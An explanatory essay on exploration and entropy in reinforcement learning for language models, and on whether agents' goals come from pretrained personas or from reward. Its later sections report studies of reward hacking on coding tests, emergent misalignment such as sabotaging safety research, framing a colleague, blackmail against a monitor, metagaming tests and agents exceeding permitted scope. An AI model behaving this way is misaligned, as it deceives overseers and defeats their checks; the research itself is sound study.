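In 2025 the foundation held a contest on an early version with six games. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), three private games decided the ranking. The number of completed levels counted first, and the number of actions only broke ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game.

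The winner, StochasticGoose from the research company Tufa Labs, used a small convolutional network without any language pretraining. While playing, the network learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and the agent favoured those actions. The network could therefore learn from every action, long before the agent completed a level. Its designers still supplied one piece of prior knowledge, that actions with a visible effect are worth trying.

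The contest suited an agent that learns through extensive trial and error. Under the 2026 scoring rule, an agent that needs 100 times as many actions as people to finish a level would score 0.01% for that level, and the official limit would stop it long before it finished. The winner's result therefore shows that an agent can make progress in these games without knowledge from text, but not that it can learn them as quickly as people do.

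### What a higher score would show

The official leaderboard described in *ARC-AGI-3* uses no harness. Every model gets the same short prompt, which contains little beyond the fact that it is playing a game and its goal is to win. Results that depend on special harnesses go on a separate community leaderboard, where developers report their own scores and the ARC Prize Foundation does not normally check them. The foundation expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models, as step-by-step reasoning did with o1.

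The release scores describe only the models of March 2026. A later model could score higher because it is better at general reasoning, or because its developers trained it on many similar games, which would replace an unhelpful prior with a more suitable one. The foundation warned about such training because it suspected that it had already happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on one of them, the model correctly matched numbers to colours, although the prompt did not explain the code. To make such training less useful for ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games different from the public ones.

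The scores also aren't evidence that an agent would do better without a prior. An agent gets only five times as many actions as a person, so one that starts from random weights has almost no time to learn what the keys do. Any agent with a high score must have started with general knowledge, as the human players did.

Researchers are still working on better harnesses. *VISTA* (2026), for example, describes a visual harness for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on the 25 public games. Results on those games are weaker evidence of how an agent handles unfamiliar situations, because the public games are easier than the private ones and developers can study them in advance.

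### Greedy choices

An agent can also fail by settling too early on an option that works fairly well. The simplest test is a multi-armed bandit, a row of buttons that give points with different, unknown probabilities. Suppose button A gives 1 point 40% of the time, button B gives 1 point 80% of the time, and the agent has 50 presses. If its first press of A earns a point and it never tries B, it ends with about 21 points on average. If it first presses each button five times and then keeps to the one that gave more points, it averages about 36.5. Always pressing B would average 40, but the agent doesn't know at the start which button is better.

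Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied language models in bandits, in bandits where the best choice depends on extra information, and in tic-tac-toe. They examined three failures:

- **Greediness:** the model keeps choosing the best action it has tried so far and leaves others untested.
- **Frequency bias:** the model repeats the action that appears most often in its recent history, even if that action pays badly.
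- **The knowing-doing gap:** the model has the knowledge to choose well but does not act on it.

One might expect next-token prediction to produce frequency bias, since a pattern that has repeated several times in a text often continues. In a bandit, the history records the agent's own earlier choices, so copying it can lead the agent to keep repeating an action it first chose by chance.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on reasoning the models had written themselves. After this training, the models explored more and made better decisions. They also acted on their knowledge more often, which narrowed the knowing-doing gap but did not close it. The researchers also tried adding exploration directly, for instance by having the agent sometimes choose at random, as DQN did in Atari games.

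### How training uses up entropy

In these experiments reinforcement learning increased exploration, but in training on mathematics and code it often does the opposite. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p(a) · log p(a)

With two options and natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0.69 when each option has a probability of 0.5, 0.20 when the split is 0.95 to 0.05, and 0.06 when it is 0.99 to 0.01. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the decline in entropy during training as a feedback loop. Rewards make successful tokens more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives. It then finds fewer new successes, and training reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours. By the end of this process, called entropy collapse, the model gives confident answers but has stopped learning.

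Not every reward starts the loop. Raising a rare action's probability from 0.05 to 0.5 increases the entropy from 0.20 to 0.69, and entropy falls only if the action goes on to become dominant. Researchers have therefore tried to find out which tokens cause the collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes it mainly to tokens with positive advantages. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it more narrowly to further training on tokens that appear in correct answers and already have a very high probability. With those tokens left out of the updates, entropy rose during training in all three models tested, instead of falling.

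If this explanation is right, pretrained models are especially prone to losing variety in their outputs. They start out almost certain about many tokens, and GRPO gives every token in a correct answer the same positive advantage, including the ones the model was already almost certain to choose. A pretrained model also has much less variety to lose than a random network, and more of that variety is useful. A random network choosing evenly from 50,000 tokens starts with an entropy of 10.8 nats, but nearly everything it produces is nonsense.

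Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple relation between a model's entropy and its score R:

R = −a · e^H + b

The values of a and b depend on the model and the training data. The score rises as entropy falls, but each further reduction gains less, and the highest possible score is b − a, reached at zero entropy. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, for example, the score is 0.33 at an entropy of 1, 0.44 at 0.5 and 0.50 at zero. According to the summary of their findings in *R^3* (2026), entropy collapses early in training and performance then levels off too soon.

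The formula describes how entropy and score move together, so it does not prove that keeping entropy high would raise the final score. Entropy also counts useless variety, so adding random tokens would increase it without helping the model find better solutions. But the relation fits the finding that pass@k can fall at large k while pass@1 improves.

The obvious remedies for entropy collapse have had mixed results. Raising the sampling temperature makes less likely tokens more common, but *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that this only delays the collapse. The paper also reports that a common design, putting more weight on tokens where the model is uncertain, often fails because it makes the changes in entropy larger. A KL penalty can preserve entropy, but it also holds the model near its starting point.

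The results in bandits and mathematics probably differ because exploration happens within a single episode in a bandit, but across separate attempts in a mathematics problem with one final reward. A bandit agent that tests several buttons early can earn more later in the episode, so training can reward exploration. An attempt at a mathematics problem earns nothing extra for being different from the others, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to keep its answers varied.

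### The case for learning from experience

Even if an agent explores widely, it may only explore methods that people would recognize. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that dependence on human knowledge now limits AI. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning as a field. Their argument has six steps:

1. Imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks, but imitation alone probably can't make it superhuman at many important ones, because new theorems and technologies are not in the data.
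2. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong agent.
3. Further progress needs data that improves as the agent does. Its own experience can provide this.
4. A person who judges an action without seeing its results cannot reward a strategy that they underestimate. Rewards should come from results, such as exam scores or tests of a new material.
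5. Human reasoning contains human mistakes. An agent trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might explain physics in theistic terms, and it could correct this only by testing its beliefs against the world.
6. Agents should therefore learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, plan by predicting the results of their actions, and develop ways of reasoning that need not resemble human thought.

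The first step is about imitation alone, so it doesn't rule out exceeding human ability by imitating first and then learning from rewards. One of Silver and Sutton's own examples, DeepMind's AlphaProof, first saw about 100,000 formal proofs that human mathematicians had created over many years, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton call the slowdown in learning from human data demonstrable but give no measurements of it.

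The fourth step applies most clearly to RLHF. Training on verifiable rewards avoids part of the problem because the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion of the method.

The fifth step raises the strongest objection to a human prior, because a mistake repeated throughout the training text could affect every attempt the model makes. A pretrained agent can also test its beliefs against the world, but only if it sometimes acts as though they might be wrong. Whether it does so depends on how much probability pretraining has left for the alternatives.

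### Sutton's objection to calling it a prior

Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, which lets it get some answers right and then learn from experience. Sutton rejected this for the following reasons:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a goal has to involve changing the world. Predicting the next token doesn't count, because the prediction has no influence on what comes next.
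2. Without a goal, there is no right thing to say and nothing to check a statement against.
3. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth. If a framework has no truth to check against, nothing in it can count as prior knowledge.
4. Language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen. They also do not change when something unexpected happens.
5. The world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so it has to keep learning from the particular people and situations it meets.
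6. Methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that learn from experience and improve with more computation. Sutton made a similar historical argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

Patel replied that a model trained to solve Olympiad mathematics problems does seem to have the goal of getting them right. Sutton accepted that such a model has a goal in some sense, but considered mathematics a special case. He argued that working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world by acting.

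The argument about truth and goals is a serious objection to pretraining alone, but a much weaker one once reinforcement learning begins, because the reward then defines what counts as right and each attempt tests what the model expected. Sutton himself says that people can give a reinforcement learning agent prior knowledge, since the agent can check it against the reward. A language model's initial habits can serve as that prior knowledge, even if nothing defined them as right or wrong when the model learned them. In Carta and colleagues' grid world, these habits made learning much faster.

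Sutton's historical argument does not depend on how one defines a prior. He grants that starting from human knowledge and then adding methods that scale need not be bad in principle, but says that it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculates that this is because researchers become psychologically attached to the human-knowledge approach. AlphaGo Zero is the best example in support of his view. AlphaStar is evidence against it, at least for the amount of training in its ablations, because the agent became much stronger when human games guided its play throughout.

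Sutton also favours another kind of learned starting point. A child has to learn about the world from the beginning, he notes, but developers could copy what one digital agent has learned into the next. He thinks this would matter much more than learning from people. He and Patel therefore disagree mainly about where an agent's initial knowledge should come from, and less about whether it should have any.

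### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, replied to the interview in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), then expanded on his reply in a conversation that Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy*. Sutton had pointed to animals, which learn without being shown the right actions. Karpathy answers that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run a few minutes after birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have built in much of the ability.

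Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because he sees it as a practical substitute for evolution, which developers don't know how to repeat. Pretraining produces a starting point with enough built-in knowledge and intelligence for reinforcement learning to work. At OpenAI, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Without a language model, the agent received too few rewards to learn. Karpathy now thinks that project was far too early and that the field's focus on games was a misstep.

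Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning more than it passes on knowledge. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, too little to specify every connection in a brain, while pretraining sets every weight in a network directly. Karpathy agreed that the comparison needed refining. In his view, pretraining fills the network with facts and, separately, develops general procedures, such as learning from examples in the prompt.

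Karpathy suspects that the facts models learn in pretraining hold them back. He says agents rely on these facts too much and do poorly in situations unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to remove much of this knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving ability. This brings him closer to Sutton, since both think human knowledge can become a limit, although Karpathy would still use human text to build the core.

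Nobody knows how cleanly a pretrained model's knowledge of facts can be separated from its knowledge of procedures. Reid and colleagues' robot experiments suggest that pretraining on text can teach a network something useful beyond facts, but the improvement was small. Many facts also serve as procedures. For example, an agent that knows a locked door usually has a key somewhere knows to look for the key next.

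### New attempts without human text

Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London laboratory, to test the idea. Huang and Lin announced in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the venture capital firm Sequoia was backing it. The laboratory plans to build a "superlearner" without pretraining that would discover all its knowledge, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience.

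Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from experience. Their target, according to Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is a network with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and stays coherent. It would have to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old skills. Sutton considers this problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm for networks that keep learning. He also credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence, a more generous view than his interview with Patel might suggest.

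Both descriptions are an investor's accounts of plans, so they are not evidence that the approach works. DreamerV3 is a more concrete precedent. It started from random weights and learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, but its designers chose which items earned rewards. A general agent without human text would need some other way to decide what is worth learning. It would also have to learn language through contact with people before anyone could give it a task in words.

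## What the agent's goals and habits take from pretraining

An agent that starts without human text can get its goals only from its rewards and from whatever its designers build in. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right earned the same reward as looking for the coin. The agent learned to run to the right, a mistaken habit that still involved only the game.

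A pretrained language model starts with much more to draw on than an agent trained from scratch. To predict the next line of a story in which two former colleagues want the same job, it has to represent what each of them wants and knows. It can therefore continue a text in the manner of a careful engineer, a swindler or a science fiction robot before it receives any reward. Reward makes some of these behaviors more likely and alters them. Researchers disagree about how much such characters still shape an agent's motives after extensive reinforcement learning.

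### The persona account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the agent's goals and habits come mostly from pretraining. In their account, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" refines the model's idea of who the Assistant is. That character's traits then largely determine how the finished system behaves.

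Under this account, one can predict what a model will learn from an example by asking what sort of character would respond that way. Suppose the model initially assigns a 98% probability to an honest Assistant, who cheats on 1% of coding tasks, and 2% to a malicious one, who cheats on half. After one example of cheating, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the malicious character to about 50%. If the user had asked for the cheating and both characters would have complied 90% of the time, the probability would stay at 2%.

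Real training adjusts weights and does not apply Bayes' rule directly, but some experiments fit the idea. Marks and colleagues describe a model that other researchers trained on statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing this. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". That goal is a common example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged it.

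Researchers also found evidence inside GPT-4o, where a pattern of internal activity strongly controlled whether the model behaved harmfully after narrow fine-tuning on bad examples. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a sceptical essay, illustrates this selection by comparing the model to a market in which traders bet on the next words. Pretraining has already bankrupted the traders who predict nonsense, so training on a helpful reply only has to move money from those who expected a grumpy refusal to those who expected "Of course!". This would help explain how rewards that carry so little information can change an agent's manner so much.

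Marks and colleagues accept that a network trained from random weights to play chess or Go has goals unrelated to any persona. They expect further training of a language model to reuse personas because reusing them is a simple way to fit the training data, much as evolution adapted one forelimb structure for many animals. They also think this account could become less accurate with much more training.

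### The expectation that reward takes over

The opposing view is that heavy reinforcement learning makes an agent care increasingly about reward, or about whatever it believes indicates reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal, and an agent that wants it only has to reason about how to score well. An agent that wanted something else, such as influence, would first have to work out that scoring well now would help it later.

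Training on many kinds of task could strengthen this motive. A trick that works on only one of 1,000 kinds of task is reinforced only there, whereas the thought "work out how this will be scored" can earn reward on all of them. *Physics of RL* shows in a mathematical toy model that reasoning about reward can dominate after training even when it starts out rarer, if the tasks are diverse enough. The diversity required, plotted against the starting probability, is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor each time.

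The two views lead to different predictions:

| | If character decides | If reward decides |
|---|---|---|
| After learning to cheat on one task | Other traits of people who cheat also appear | Cheating appears wherever it might raise a score |
| If the prompt permits the cheating | Cheating says less about character, so it spreads less | Permission matters little to what the agent pursues |
| When nothing in sight resembles a score | The agent behaves as its character would | The reward motive gives little guidance |
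| After much more reinforcement learning | The character becomes more definite | Clues about scoring outweigh character and instructions |

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* takes a more radical position. It is mainly about far more capable future systems, and it predicts that they will differ systematically from today's language models even if the same research produces them. Experiments on current models cannot settle that claim.

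### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran the main experiment on this question, reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained models on coding tasks whose tests could be fooled, so a model could earn the reward without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. The models learned about possible cheats either from hints in the prompt or from training on synthetic documents before reinforcement learning.

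Once a model had learned to cheat, the researchers tested it in unrelated situations. Anthropic's article *The persona selection model* reports that the model sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Behaviour like this, which goes against what the developers intended, is called misalignment. The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated, but it did not show misalignment in other situations. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

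The reward favoured cheating in both versions, so reward alone does not easily explain the difference. The persona account does, because in human writing people who cheat unasked are often dishonest in other ways, while people who break a system when asked to may just be doing their job. The comparison is imperfect, because a prompt that permits cheating can also make the model start cheating sooner and so change the attempts it learns from.

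A blank agent could not generalise in this way. If a network with random weights learned to write programs and to end them before the tests ran, it might end other programs early too, but nothing in its training would connect this habit with sabotage or world domination. A sentence in the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable would be meaningless to the network unless earlier rewards had given it a meaning. This can only be inferred, because a blank agent could not learn the coding tasks.

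### Replications on open models

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described the possible cheats in the prompt. In one of their later evaluations, the model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, it could use blackmail to block a new system that would monitor it.

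Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. When the prompt described the cheating as aligned behaviour, the model's final misalignment score was very similar to that of models that had never cheated. The researchers ran each condition five times, so one unusual run is unlikely to explain the result.

The effect is less reliable in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models. With hints in the prompt, the models usually learned to cheat, but the four most misaligned runs listed scored only 4.0% to 6.4% for overall misalignment. With synthetic documents instead of hints, one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed its colleague in 65% of trials, but another run with the same set-up did so in 39%. The GPT-OSS models did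 not learn to cheat from the documents. Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, and agreed with a reader that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made the result hard to interpret.

This inconsistency doesn't refute the persona account, because models with different pretraining could associate cheating with different things. But that means the account can explain almost any result after the fact. A stronger test would measure what a model associates with cheating before reinforcement learning, then use that to predict how far the misalignment will spread.

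Jose and Stastny came closer to such a test when they tried to change the association in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model spoke more favourably about cheating, defended this view when challenged and approved more of its own cheating answers. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents, with overall scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

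The documents caused some misalignment on the blackmail test, but the gap remained when the researchers left that test out. In a different case, documents did steer later learning. When documents linked cheating with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat later showed those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. If so, the connection between cheating and bad character is deeply embedded, as the persona account would suggest. But the experiment also shows that a model's stated beliefs are a poor guide to how its character will change.

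### Pretraining on text about AI

If motives come from characters in text, then descriptions of AI systems should matter especially, because the Assistant is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of such text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as designing a successor that was loyal to its developers or to the model itself. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training:

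| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios the added documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. The positive documents had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the negative ones had a small effect that did not.

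All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between answers. The effect of the positive documents survived. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the usual text. However, the model trained on extra negative documents also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on the usual text, which would be surprising if the documents simply acted as good and bad role models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

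This is good evidence that pretraining text affects a model's choices on short questions, but only weak evidence about models trained with heavy reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues did not train on verifiable rewards, and their models were too weak for long tasks with tools. They also found that positive text about AI did not prevent misalignment from spreading after training on narrowly harmful examples.

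*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily later training can undo such effects. The models worked as dispatchers who choose a ship for each trading voyage. During midtraining, some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both groups then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice.

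The earlier documents determined which motive the models learned from these ambiguous examples. When the motives later conflicted, models trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time. But when the researchers changed just 164 of the examples to favour the other motive, these rates fell to 13% and 46%. The model that now mostly ignored the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

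Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence even without conflicting examples. With a different model, Gemma 4 26B, the midtraining documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning, but by only about 8% after GRPO without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the profitable ship. Comparing prices is simpler than applying seven rules, which may be why reinforcement learning led the model to maximize profit. This result goes against the hope that a motive learned from text will last, but it doesn't show that the model wanted reward, because maximizing profit was a motive within the task, much like running to the right in the coin game.

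Other studies have found mixed results on whether the effects of midtraining last. Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kutasov and colleagues in which some effects survived both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects often did not survive further training.

### Signs that training makes models seek reward

The most direct evidence for the opposing view comes from Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems. They use synthetic documents to give a model contrasting beliefs, then measure whether its behaviour follows the reward. Apollo Research reports that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training. The resulting models may act against their developers' intentions when they believe doing so will earn more reward.

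A model may also begin to reason about how it is being tested or scored, which *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls metagaming. Near the end of one reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, OpenAI found this reasoning so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in a test. The model could also guess wrong about what a test rewarded. For example, it might recognize a safety test and conclude that it had to obey every instruction, including dangerous ones, to pass.

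Schoen describes a toy test in which hints about reward conflict with direct instructions. During a reinforcement learning run that was part of training OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, the model increasingly followed the hints over the instructions. According to a reader's comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower on the test than the other two versions. Later safety training may therefore have reduced the tendency, although the comparison does not isolate its effect.

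In several incidents in 2026, trained agents went outside their permitted scope to get better test scores. These incidents fit the view that reward comes to determine an agent's goals, but an agent playing a character who wants to win at any cost might do the same. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the everyday version of this behaviour, such as writing the expected test results into a program, as still somewhat incoherent.

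Even reward-seeking may come partly from pretraining. DQN learned to score higher on Atari games without any concept of a score, while a language model that reasons about what a grader will check is using an idea it could have learned from text. Marks and colleagues also describe how a model rewarded for keeping users talking might learn to switch to whichever character held each user's attention. No single character would need to have the goal of keeping users talking, because training would have built that goal into how the model chooses characters.
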